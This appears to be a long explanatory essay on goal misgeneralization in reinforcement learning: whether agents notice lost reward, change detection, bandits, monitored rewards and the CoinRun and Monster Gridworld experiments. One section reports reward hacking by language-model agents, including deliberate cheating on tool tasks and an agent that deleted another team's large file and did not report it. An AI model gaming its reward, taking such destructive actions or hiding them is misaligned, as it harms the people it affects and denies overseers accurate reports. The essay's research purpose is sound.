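A longer record of the agent's behaviour cannot, in general, show whether it lacked an ability or pursued another goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They wanted to infer human preferences from human behaviour, but their argument applies to any policy. They split a policy $\pi$ into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour, so that $p(R)=\pi$. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner produces the same policy whatever the reward.

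The sphere agent's behaviour can be split into a planner and a goal in more than one way. The agent could be a good planner whose goal is to stay with the partner, or it could aim for points and move well but treat the partner's route as correct whatever the penalties. The first agent has the wrong goal and the second has a flaw in its reasoning, yet both can make the same movements in every possible episode. Choosing the simpler explanation does not help in general. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest splits include absurd ones, such as an agent with no goal or one whose goal is to do exactly what it does, and that a reasonable split always has a rival of similar complexity with the opposite goal. To choose between them, an observer has to add assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or mistake.

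The theorem applies to an observer who knows the policy perfectly but knows nothing else about where it came from. Researchers who train an agent also know its training history, can look inside the network, and can train it further to see what it learns easily. Much of the disagreement concerns facts they could check, though some of it would still depend on which description people find natural.

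### What "should notice" can mean

People who say that the agent should have noticed the penalties may mean different things. Shah and colleagues mostly judge by the designers' purpose. They distinguish the ideal objective (what the designers have in mind), the design objective (what they write into the training) and the revealed objective (what best describes the resulting behaviour). Here the reward rule expressed the designers' wishes correctly, and the behaviour departed from both. By that standard the agent should have noticed, and its failure is a fault whatever the cause. But the designers' wishes give us no reason to predict that a trained network will share them.

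The agent can also be judged by the goal it was effectively pursuing, and this standard may give the opposite answer. If the agent is best described as pursuing the goal of staying with its partner, it was succeeding throughout, and the penalties were irrelevant to that goal. If it is better described as collecting points while wrongly assuming that its partner is reliable, the penalties were the information it needed to correct this mistake.

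A well-known argument in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, supports the first of these descriptions. According to this argument, a trained policy need not have reward as its goal. During training, the algorithm uses reward, a number, to strengthen whatever computations came before it. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the parts of its network that recognise rubbish and carry it to the bin, and none of those parts has to represent the reward. Training also cannot favour a policy that seeks reward over one that seeks something that always came with reward, because both score the same. In the anti-expert agent's training, visiting spheres in the order the guide had shown was almost always rewarded.

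The argument's supporters accept that it has limits. They made it for algorithms that adjust a policy directly, whereas an agent that plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward does have reward as its target. Language models differ too, because they have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. They may therefore already have reward-seeking reasoning, which training may strengthen.

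More importantly for the sphere agent, a policy can use reward as evidence without valuing it. If the agent's only goal were to visit the spheres in the correct order, a penalty would still be useful because it shows that the last move was wrong. The agent that learned to experiment used its rewards this way. So we cannot assume that a policy will respond to a penalty just because penalties shaped it in training. But a policy that had the intended goal and the skill to act on the evidence would have had a reason to respond.

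"Should" can also express a standard of competence, by which an agent that keeps repeating a failing method is not very capable, whatever its goal. But whether a method is failing depends on the goal. An agent that aims to follow its partner ought to notice when it loses sight of the partner, but need not notice that it is losing points. The critics' objection relies on this meaning of "should". If responding to failure is part of being capable, an agent that never responds has shown a lack of capability that its other skills do not make up for.

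### Tests that could separate the explanations

Altering the reward input is probably the easiest test, because it needs no further training. The experimenter changes only the reward that the network receives. In one version, the agent follows the anti-expert and receives zeros in place of penalties. If it behaves just as before, the penalties were not affecting its choices in that situation. In another version, the agent is alone and receives a false penalty after a correct move. Early in an episode, it cannot tell that the penalty is false, because the order is hidden. If it then tries a different sphere, it can respond to penalties, and the presence of a guide must somehow prevent it from doing so. If it continues as before, that would support the critics.

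*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) develops a systematic version of this idea for language models that also process images. For a task $X$ that depends on certain prerequisites, it measures the probability of success in three conditions, with the prerequisites left alone, supplied correctly, and corrupted:

$$Cap(X;a)=P\big(X=1\mid do(A=a)\big).$$

Here $a$ is the condition, and $do$ means the experimenter imposes it. If the model succeeds when given the prerequisites, the problem was with them. If it still fails, the problem is with the task itself.

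In the field of spheres, an agent needs to know a better route before it can leave a wrong guide. An experimenter could provide one by letting the agent walk the correct route until it had memorised it, and only then introducing the anti-expert. The episode in which the guide changed route comes close to this. It would be worth repeating many times with a different bot as the wrong guide, so that the agent does not see its trusted guide change course. If the agent still followed the wrong guide, not knowing the order could hardly be the reason.

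Repetition also helps because Shah and colleagues compared overall scores, and an average can hide a few episodes in which an agent broke away. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) separates two kinds of loss that a single success rate does not distinguish. In its worked example, a model starts by solving nine of ten tasks on every attempt. It has lost capability if it later solves six on every attempt and four on none, and has become unreliable if it still solves nine, but each only on some attempts. The same analysis would suit the sphere agent. If the agent sometimes left the anti-expert and completed the correct cycle, it could do so in principle, although a few lucky escapes would not be enough to show this.

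Researchers could also check whether the agent's memory holds a record of the penalties. The usual method is to train a *probe*, a small model that predicts some fact from the activity inside a network. The probe should predict something the agent would need in order to change course, such as how many penalties it has received since the partner appeared, or which pairs of spheres have already failed. Predicting the latest reward would prove little, because the network receives that number as an input. Researchers should also try a probe on an untrained network of the same design, because recurrent networks can retain traces of past inputs without having learned anything. If a probe could identify the failed pairs from the trained network's activity but not from the untrained network's, the agent would be keeping the relevant evidence. The agent might still not use that evidence, so the experimenter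 would then have to alter the activity and see whether the agent's route changed.

Some recent work directly tests whether low reward comes from a wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trains agents in environments where a proxy goal and the intended goal agree in some levels and conflict in others. It measures performance where the goals agree to check whether the agents are still capable, then measures how well they achieve the proxy goal where the two conflict. In one environment, a mouse collects keys to open chests. The levels where the goals conflict have at most three chests within reach, so a mouse that carries more than three keys probably overvalues keys. The paper concludes that the agents kept enough ability in those levels to pursue the proxy.

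The sphere agent would pass this check easily, because it followed correct guides well and wrong ones just as closely. For the mouse, passing is fairly convincing evidence of a wrong goal, since walking to a chest takes much the same skill as walking to a key. For the sphere agent, the main doubt is whether it could do without a guide, and following one well doesn't show that.

Briefly training the finished agent further with misleading guides would address that doubt most directly, and Shah and colleagues' definition calls for this test. Researchers would train the finished agent and a new, untrained network on a mixture of correct and incorrect guides, then pair both with wrong guides in unfamiliar fields. If the finished agent learned to leave the wrong guides and find the order in a small fraction of the time the new network needed, it would count as having been capable all along. The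 extra training might still have taught the skill rather than revealed it. To reduce that risk, researchers could tune the agent on four spheres and test it on five, where it would have to reason through more possible orders than it had practised.

Researchers should record separately whether the agent stops following the guide and whether it finds the correct order. A tuned agent might soon stop following wrong guides and then avoid the spheres, as the agents trained without a guide did. Its score would rise, but that wouldn't show that it could explore.

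## When can a lost reward be detected, and when is exploring worth its cost?

An agent can respond to a lost reward only if it receives some sign of the loss, and changing its behaviour makes sense only if something better may be available. The sphere agent received such a sign because Shah and colleagues gave it the previous reward as an observation. Many agents in use receive no such sign. For example, the scanner at the workbench costs money to run, so the engineers may well remove it once training ends.

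### When the reward is out of sight

Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, model this situation. A Markov decision process is the standard description of a reinforcement learning problem, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The monitored version adds a second process, the monitor, between the environment and the agent. At every step the environment produces a reward $r^e_t$, but the agent receives

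$$\hat r_t \sim \mathcal{M}(r^e_t, s^m_t, a^m_t),$$

where $s^m_t$ is the state of the monitor (whether a sensor is on, say) and $a^m_t$ is an action that affects it, such as asking for feedback. What arrives may be the true reward or a blank, $\bot$. Monitoring can also carry a cost or benefit of its own, $r^m_t$. The agent's task is to maximise the discounted sum of $r^e_t + r^m_t$, including the rewards it never sees.

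A blank is different from a reward of zero. In the paper's example, a household robot spills water while its owner is out. Nobody complains, but the spill is as bad as it would have been with the owner in the room. The robot should not treat silence as approval or learn to break the sensors to avoid bad feedback. In the warehouse without a scanner, twenty trips for nuts leave the same twenty blanks as twenty trips for bolts. However capable the robot is, it can't detect the swap from that record, so it would need another clue, such as the weight of what it carries.

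Sometimes the agent can get the missing information by giving up some reward. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. The agent starts near the left end and can see what a coin is worth only if it has first pressed a button, which reduces its reward. A common way to explore is to assume that anything untried is valuable and correct the estimate once the reward is seen. Here the agent sees no reward without pressing the button, so both coins stay equally promising and it takes the nearer one every time. It never presses the button, because doing so seems only to lose reward. The paper's method ignores these estimates when it explores. It counts how often the agent has taken each action in each situation, and from time to time sends the agent to the combination with the lowest count.

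Some rewards also stay hidden whatever the agent does. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with three ways to go. One leads to gold, one leads to a snake, and the third leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent can never observe which. The paper's algorithm tries the third way enough times to be confident that it will learn nothing there, then assumes the worst and takes the gold, even though it may be missing the treasure.

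An agent can also learn to predict rewards and rely on its predictions when the real rewards are hidden. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested this with a simulated robot that waters eight plants. It earns 1 point for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. In one version, it sees these rewards only if it asks for monitoring, and it loses 0.2 points each time it asks. A robot that treated hidden rewards as zeros ended up asking constantly. Another, which learned only from the rewards it saw, kept asking whenever it watered a plant. A third learned to predict the rewards, soon stopped asking, and came close to the best possible score.

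The third robot does best while the rewards stay fixed, as they did in this experiment. If the rewards changed, it would be the worst placed, because it has stopped requesting feedback and would keep relying on its predictions. The robot that constantly requested feedback would detect the change on its next step.

Predictions can also fail where the robot has never had feedback. In another version, monitoring covered only half the room, and the other half contained cacti, which the robot should not water. It watered them about as often as the ordinary plants. Mohammedalamen and Bowling then trained 500 separate reward models and optimised the policy against the most pessimistic of ten models drawn at random. For one unfamiliar type of plant, this cut watering from an average of four times an episode to about a fifth of that, while the robot went on watering the familiar plants. An agent can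 use disagreement among the models to detect that a situation is new, but this helps much less when a familiar situation looks the same and its reward has changed.

### How many failures are enough

Suppose the scanner stays on, but shelf A was never perfectly reliable. A trip there used to bring a bolt with probability 0.8, and after a reorganisation the probability is 0.2. A single nut is weak evidence of the change, since one trip in five brought a nut before, so how many nuts should the agent see before it concludes that the shelf has changed?

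The usual measure of evidence is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of an observation if the change has happened divided by its probability if it hasn't. For a nut this is 0.8/0.2, or 4, and for a bolt it is 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. Each failure therefore multiplies the odds of a change by 4 and each success divides them by 4. After $k$ more failures than successes,

$$\text{odds of a change} = \text{prior odds} \times 4^{k}.$$

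If the robot starts with odds of 1 to 99 that a change has occurred, three net failures bring them to 64 to 99 and a fourth to 256 to 99, past even odds. If it starts at 1 to 9,999, it needs seven, so starting odds about a hundred times lower require only three more failures. A robot with a prior of zero will explain every failure as bad luck, because zero multiplied by any power of 4 is still zero.

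This calculation assumes that the change happened before the first of these trips or not at all. In practice a change can come at any time, and a long record of success makes it harder to detect. If the robot added up the evidence from its whole history, fifteen bolts before the reorganisation would cancel the first fifteen nuts after it.

CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), a rule that the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero. *Quickest Change Detection in Adaptive Censoring Sensor Networks* (2015) gives it in this form:

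$$W_n = \max\!\left(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ln\frac{p_1(x_n)}{p_0(x_n)}\right), \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

Here $x_n$ is the latest observation, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ are its probabilities before and after the change. The rule raises an alarm when $W_n$ reaches a threshold $h$. As *Sequential Detection of Regime Changes in Neural Data* (2018) explains, $W_n$ is the strongest evidence for a change in the observations so far, over every possible starting point. For shelf A, the rule is easy to apply by hand with a count that goes up by one for a nut and down by one for a bolt, but never below zero.

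Before a change, the log of the likelihood ratio is negative on average, so the total keeps falling back to zero. After a change it is positive on average. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) identifies this average gain with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For shelf A it is

$$D = 0.8\ln 4 - 0.2\ln 4 = 0.6\ln 4 \approx 0.83$$

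per trip. The delay before an alarm is roughly the threshold divided by this gain. With a threshold of four net failures, that gives $4/0.6$, or about seven trips. The exact averages follow from the rule and the two probabilities:

| Threshold (net failures) | Average trips between false alarms | Average trips from change to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 560 | 6.1 |
| 7 | 36,395 | 11.1 |

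Moving the threshold from four to seven makes false alarms 65 times rarer, but detection takes five more trips. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) cites a proof that, for any limit on how often false alarms may occur, no rule has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. The proof assumes that the agent knows both probabilities and that the observations are independent, which few trained agents could count on.

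If the chance of a bolt drops from 0.8 to 0.6, the average gain in evidence is only about 0.10 per trip, and an alarm takes about eight times as long as for the larger fall, given the same protection against false alarms. The robot loses a third as much per trip, so it loses more in total before it detects the smaller fall.

Richer observations shorten the detection delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same theory to language models that begin to make things up, using a signal of 33 numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). The signal carries about 3.5 units of evidence per token on the same scale. If the detector is allowed one false alarm every 100 tokens on average, its theoretical minimum delay is 1.3 tokens. The same formula gives about five and a half trips for shelf A, where the robot's only observations are bolts and nuts.

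By these standards, the sphere agent had plenty of evidence. Suppose an agent following a correct guide were still penalised at one sphere in twenty through its own mistakes, while an agent following the anti-expert were penalised at every sphere. Each penalty would then multiply the odds of a bad guide by 20, and four in a row would make a bad guide more likely than not, even from prior odds of 1 to 9,999. These figures are invented, but the real agent received far more than four penalties. Either it never combined them in this way or it behaved as though a bad guide were impossible.

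### Why a rise is harder to see than a fall

So far the robot has obtained its evidence without exploring, by continuing to act as before. It would not discover an improvement elsewhere this way, such as the shortcut in Sutton's maze.

Statisticians study this difference with *bandit problems*, named after slot machines, in which a player repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's reward. They usually measure performance by *regret*, the reward a player misses compared with the best possible policy. When rewards can change, that policy is to pick whichever option is best at the time. Garivier and Moulines studied rewards that stay constant for long periods and then jump in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008).

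They began with UCB-1, a standard method for rewards that never change. It scores each option by its average reward so far plus a bonus, and picks the option with the highest score. The bonus is proportional to $\sqrt{\log t / N}$, where $t$ is the number of plays so far and $N$ is the number of plays of that option. Like Sutton's bonus, it makes the player return to neglected options, but a poor option gets only about $\log T$ plays out of $T$.

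In one simulation of 10,000 plays, option 1 gave a reward with probability 0.5 and option 2 with probability 0.3. Option 3's probability started at 0.4, rose to 0.9 at play 3,000 and fell back to 0.4 at play 5,000. UCB-1 detected the rise quickly because it had tried option 3 so seldom that its exploration bonus was still large. After the fall, it took a very long time to return to option 1.

This looks like the wrong way round, since the fall was the change the player could see without exploring. The problem was that the player averaged over all its past results. After 2,000 results at 0.9, the average takes another 8,000 results at 0.4 to drop to 0.5 (ignoring the bonus), and only 5,000 plays were left. So an agent that weights all its past results equally will be slow to act on a lost reward even when the evidence is complete and takes no exploring to get.

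Garivier and Moulines tested two remedies. One gives older rewards progressively less weight, and the other uses only the most recent plays, about 1,200 in this simulation. Both lost much less time after the changes, but an agent that forgets has to keep checking options it already knew to be poor.

Some price is unavoidable. Suppose that a player samples a poor option $N$ times over $T$ plays. Somewhere there must be a gap of about $T/N$ plays without a sample, and if the option becomes the best one during that gap, the player misses the improvement. More sampling costs more when nothing changes, and less sampling leaves longer gaps. Garivier and Moulines make this exact. If $R$ is a policy's expected regret when nothing changes, then there is a changed version of the problem in which its expected regret is at least $C\,T/R$, where $C$ depends on the rewards. The product of the two is therefore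 at least $CT$, and the larger of them satisfies

$$\max(R, R^{*}) \ge \sqrt{C\,T},$$

where $R^{*}$ is the regret in the changed version. Over 10,000 plays, with $C$ near 1, the balance lies at a regret of about 100. A policy that does much better than that in a stable world, with a regret of about $\log T$ (roughly 9), exposes itself to one of about $T/\log T$, or 1,100.

The warning also applies to the least-visited-first method for the corridor with the button. The method reliably handles hidden rewards, but it revisits each action only about $\log t$ times, so the agent could take a long time to notice an improvement that comes late in its life.

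However, the bound comes from a case where an option the player has been avoiding improves, so it has little bearing on a fall in the current one. For shelf A, a threshold of seven net failures detects the fall in about 11 trips, with a false alarm every 36,000 trips or so, and needs no exploration beforehand. If the robot remembers that shelf B used to be nearly as good, and B has not changed, it can go straight there. The problem becomes hard again if the bolts have moved to a place the robot has never found worthwhile, as in the original swap, because the fall at A and the rise at B then happen together. But the robot now knows that something has happened, so it can concentrate its exploration after the alarm instead of spreading it over all 10,000 trips.

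*Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) cites three later algorithms, from 2018 and 2019, that work this way. They run a change detector on each option's rewards, discard old results after an alarm and, like DARLING, keep a small amount of forced sampling. The forced sampling is there to detect rises in reward, so an engineer who worries only about falls could leave most of it out. Some agents that keep learning while in use have similar change detectors built in.

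### When trying something else pays

Detection tells the robot that shelf A has got worse, which is not yet a reason to try shelf B. Suppose that $H$ trips remain, that B works with probability $q$, and that a single trial will show whether it does. If it works, the robot gains $g$ on every remaining trip compared with its best alternative. If it doesn't, the trial costs $L$ and the robot goes back to the alternative. Trying B is worthwhile when

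$$q\,g\,H > (1-q)\,L.$$

In the original swap, a wrong item always loses a point and shelf A now never has bolts. If the alternative is to keep visiting A, the robot will lose a point on each trip anyway. A failed trial of B loses no more than that, so $L$ is zero and any chance of success makes the trial worthwhile, even on the last trip of the day. Before the swap, the same trial had no possible benefit, since nothing could beat the bolts at A. The penalties therefore supply evidence and also remove the potential loss from exploring. The sphere agent was in much the same position. It was already taking the largest penalty in the game at nearly every sphere, so leaving the guide could hardly have made its next visit worse.

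The robot may be able to stop, though, and standing still earns nothing, which is better than losing a point. Compared with standing still, trying B loses 1 point if it fails and gains 1 point per trip if it succeeds. With 17 trips left, trying B is worthwhile if the chance of finding bolts is better than 1 in 18.

Now suppose that shelf B is unstable, and that a wrong trip there brings down a load, which loses the robot 20 points to clear up. If the chance that B works is 0.3, the robot needs at least 47 remaining trips to justify a trial. An episode has only 20 trips, so the robot should stop. Some accidents can't be cleared up, and then $L$ includes everything the robot could have earned afterwards, so a longer future is no longer a clear argument for exploring.

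If a supervisor knows what is on the shelf, the agent can ask instead of exploring. With 17 trips left and a 0.3 chance that B works, a reliable answer is worth up to $0.3 \times 17$, or about 5 points, so asking can be worthwhile even when exploring would be too risky.

By the same reasoning, even odds of a change are a poor general threshold for acting. Suppose again that the shelves are right 80% or 20% of the time, that the swap exchanges these probabilities and, for simplicity, that one trip to B would reveal whether it has happened. A needless trip to B then loses as much as a successful switch gains on each trip. With 17 trips left, a trial is worthwhile once the odds of a swap exceed 1 to 17. If the odds start at 1 to 99, two net failures are enough to justify a trial, whereas passing even odds took four. On the final trip, the robot should try B only if a swap is more likely than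 not. Real trials of B would be noisy, so the robot would need several of them, and a little more evidence before starting.

All of this assumes that the robot knows how to perform the alternative. An agent that has learned only one behaviour may detect the loss promptly and still have a negligible $q$.

### What happened when an agent could ask

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let an agent ask for help in CoinRun, the game with the misplaced coin. They trained the agent on levels with the coin at the far right, and trained a second agent, the mentor, on levels with the coin in varying places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with the coin moved. At any step it could let the mentor choose its action, and it scored 10 for getting the coin and 0 otherwise.

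The difficulty was deciding when the agent should ask for help. Trinh and colleagues first let it ask whenever it was unsure of its next move, and they tested five measures of uncertainty based on the probabilities it gave to the possible moves. All five did better than no help, even when the agent asked rarely, and none was clearly better than the others. But the agent rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of the level. It mostly asked when it reached the right-hand wall, where the coin had always been in training.

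Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may realise at this point that there is no coin and that the level isn't ending as expected. If so, it notices the lost reward, but only after the mistake. Its training could also explain the behaviour. The level ended at the wall in training, so the agent had never learned what to do next, and its choices there would be uncertain whether or not it expected a reward.

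Trinh and colleagues then tried to catch the change earlier with an anomaly detector, a separate network that learns what training observations look like and flags anything too different. The detector worked better when given the activity inside the agent's network than when given the raw screen, where a coin fills only a few pixels. An agent that asked the mentor for help at random moments did about as well as the one using the better detector, and significantly better than the one that asked when unsure. They suspect random asking works well because it brings in the mentor early, before the agent has gone past the coin.

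To find out how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two more systems on the changed levels themselves, which would not be possible in real use. Both learned when to call the mentor and did far better than any of the earlier methods. The one given the screen called the mentor on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other, given only the first agent's internal activity, called on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges, where a good jump often led to the coin anyway. The researchers conclude that the first agent's internal activity did not represent the coin at all, since the agent could earn the full reward in training by running right.

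This is a reason for an agent to monitor its reward as well as its surroundings. It would notice a missing reward late, but it would not need a concept of a coin to do so. The experiment does not show when asking the mentor for help is worthwhile, because Trinh and colleagues included no penalty for asking in the reward. They compared the methods at equal rates of asking, because they thought the cost of a supervisor's time varies too much between applications. The mentor also took over for only one step at a time, and the agent learned nothing from this help, so it was no better prepared for the next level.

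### When the agent follows the signal and not the task

An agent that watches its reward closely may find ways to earn it without doing its task. The robot is supposed to deliver bolts, but its reward signal comes from the scanner. If it explores after a run of penalties, it may find a full shelf, or it may find that it can hold the same bolt under the scanner twenty times. Judged by the reward signal alone, the second is better because it saves the walking. *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of such behaviour in programming agents, defines *reward hacking* as optimising a reward signal at the expense of what the designer intended.

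The risk of cheating is probably highest just after honest work stops being rewarded. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which tests language models that use software tools, provides some support for this. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. The paper suggests that their training suppresses cheating only while they can still find an honest solution. In 72% of the cheating episodes, the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale for the exploit, so the cheating was often deliberate.

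Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 0.8%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal also describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

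These rates measure cheating, not how closely an agent tracks its reward. A language model usually receives no running score while it works, so it may cheat out of habits from training or because it guesses how someone will check the result. The low rates at the top of the table still show that an agent can be highly capable without cheating often.

The guarantees in the theory of monitored rewards assume a truthful monitor, which shows either the real reward or a blank. They don't cover a robot that rescans one bolt and sees a false reward, a problem Mohammedalamen and Bowling leave to future work. For now, the more practical defence is to make the reward signal harder to exploit. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes to the environment removed 87.7% of the cheating without reducing the models' success at the tasks. In the warehouse, that could mean a scanner that records each bolt's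 serial number and rewards the robot only once per bolt.

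## Why does training produce policies that ignore lost reward?

A tamper-proof scanner helps only if the robot's policy uses the readings. The robot that trained with the bolts always on shelf A ignores them. Nothing went wrong in its training, which it finished with the full 20 points an episode. But a robot that would have switched shelves after a few failures could also have finished with 20 points, so the scores did not favour learning to switch.

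### Two robots with the same score

Compare a robot that always goes to shelf A with one that goes to A but moves to B after three nuts in a row. Let $p$ be the share of training episodes that begin with the bins swapped. The expected return of either robot is then

$$J = (1-p)\,J_{\text{usual}} + p\,J_{\text{swapped}}.$$

The robot that stays with bin A and the one that is ready to switch both earn 20 points in the usual stockroom. With the bins swapped, the first ends on −20 and the second on 14. If a fraction $p$ of training episodes have swapped bins, the robot that is ready to switch therefore earns $34p$ more points on average. For one episode in a thousand, that is 0.034 points, against a total of 20. If no episodes have swapped bins, the two robots earn the same reward however long training lasts.

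This is *underdetermination*, which means that several policies fit the training results but behave differently elsewhere. Shah and colleagues say that two settings of a network's weights can both score well in training and still differ in the test. Which one training produces depends on chance, such as the random starting weights, and on the network's *inductive biases*, the kinds of solution its design and training algorithm favour.

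They give a small example without a neural network. An assistant learns to book flights from two of Alice's past choices. Alice cares most about flying non-stop, but she also likes flights that are cheap and leave during the day. Both times, she took the only non-stop flight, which left at night and cost more than one of the alternatives. An assistant that concludes Alice prefers expensive night flights predicts both choices correctly, but then books her the worst flight on the next list.

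The policy with the best training score is the one a perfect reasoner would follow if it took the training frequencies as its probabilities. If training never included a swap, this reasoner would give a swap a prior probability of zero, which no run of nuts could raise. The robot that keeps returning to A behaves like this reasoner, but training did not force it to. In a stockroom where A never fails, the robot never gets three nuts in a row, so the score doesn't constrain what it would do after them. It might switch, carry on or turn in circles. Carrying on is probably the most likely result, since "go to A" was the right answer in every situation the network met.

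Training can also weaken an agent's tendency to respond to lost reward. Suppose shelf A occasionally holds a stray nut, but nobody ever swaps the bins. A robot that leaves A after one failure then loses points at B, so the algorithm weakens its tendency to leave. The robot meets many failures in training and learns to ignore them, which is the right policy for that stockroom.

### The coin at the end of the level

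The standard demonstration uses the platform game CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels with different arrangements of obstacles and enemies, but always with the coin at the right-hand end. Only the coin earned points, and touching it ended the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent ran past it.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it often, because the coin tends to lie on the way. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a crude script that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. They think the trained agent's small lead may come from its skill at dodging monsters. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not. Langosco and colleagues found that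 their agent missed the coin less often than a policy blind to it would, so the coin may have attracted it weakly. Still, the coin clearly had little influence on where any of these agents went.

Langosco and colleagues made this failure much rarer by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, and larger shares reduced it further. In the other 98%, running to the right still led straight to the coin. Training on 100,000 different layouts had not prevented the failure, because that variety taught the agent how to cope with obstacles but nothing about the coin.

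The CoinRun agent could not have noticed that it was missing its reward. Its network received one frame of the game at a time, with no reward input, recurrent memory or stack of earlier frames. CoinRun therefore shows which goal the training instilled, but not whether an agent that observes its reward would respond to losing it.

Giving the agent its reward as an input would have helped very little on its own. In both training and testing, the reward is zero until the agent touches the coin, which ends the level. The only sign of trouble is that the level continues after the agent reaches the end wall. To use that sign, the agent needs memory, or at least a habit of turning back when there is no coin beside the wall. Shah and colleagues gave their agent a recurrent memory of 256 units, but it typically ignored the coin as well. They do not say whether it received the reward as an input. Armstrong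 and colleagues show an agent jumping against the end wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it.

### An expectation in the wrong place

The CoinRun agent did contain something like an expectation of reward, but not in the part that chose its moves. Its training method uses an *actor*, which picks the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come so that the algorithm can judge whether a move turned out better or worse than expected. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference.

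They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's value estimate was highest just in front of the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent went through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it reached it. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, but neither had learned to value the coin. In training, the coin was always by the wall at the right-hand end, so heading for the wall, moving right and heading for the coin were the same behaviour.

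It is tempting to use the critic as an alarm, since it predicts a reward at the wall and no reward comes. A rough calculation suggests that this would work badly. The usual measure of surprise is the bracket in the Q-learning update, here with the critic's estimates. While the agent jumps on the spot, the reward is 0 and the estimate stays at about the same value $V$, so the surprise at each step is

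$$0 + \gamma V - V = -0.001\,V$$

with the discount factor of 0.999 that these agents trained with. At every step the critic predicts that the coin is about to arrive. The small disappointments need some 500 steps to add up to half of the predicted reward, in a game that lasts 1,000 steps at most. A check on how long the reward is overdue, like the one in Anderson and colleagues' grid learner, would raise the alarm much sooner.

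### Shields after the monsters have gone

In CoinRun, the researchers moved the coin. Shah and colleagues also built a game, Monster Gridworld, in which the agent's own success causes the change. The agent moves around a 14 × 14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gains 1 point for each apple it collects and loses 1 point when a monster catches it without a shield. If the agent has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone.

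The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, then let it play for 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so this agent had rarely seen the grid without them in training. In the longer games, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering shields at the expense of apples. Once the monsters were gone, an agent trained on 100-step episodes picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random, and it behaved almost identically to one trained on the full 200 steps.

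The short-episode agent's behaviour lay somewhere between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters were around. Shah and colleagues also point out that its training contained the information needed to tell these goals apart, since it had earned points for apples and never for picking up a shield. This information wasn't enough, because a policy that overvalued shields still did well in 25-step episodes.

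This fits the definition of a payoff change, but it is hard to catch because picking up a shield earns nothing either before or after the monsters disappear. The shield was valuable because it prevented penalties, so the agent receives no penalty when the shield becomes useless. Instead, it loses the apples it could have eaten. An agent that watched only for falling rewards might see its situation improve, since nothing attacks it any more. To behave well, it has to respond to the empty grid, which it can see, but it had little practice at that in 25-step episodes.

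### How rare is too rare?

The calculation for the two robots generalises. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* considers a set of levels, an intended goal and a proxy goal. In most training levels, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. In a *distinguishing* level, some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best possible return on the intended goal by more than $C$. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and let $\beta$ be their share in use, which is larger. Returns run from 0 to 1. No real training run finds the perfect policy, so suppose it finds one whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

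The paper's first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, then some policy that is good enough to pass in training pursues the proxy perfectly in use and falls more than $\beta C$ short on the intended goal. The proof uses a policy that follows the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing in the ordinary levels and at most 1 in the distinguishing levels, which make up a share $\alpha$ of training, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$ and therefore at most $\varepsilon$. In use, it loses more than $C$ in a share $\beta$ of the levels.

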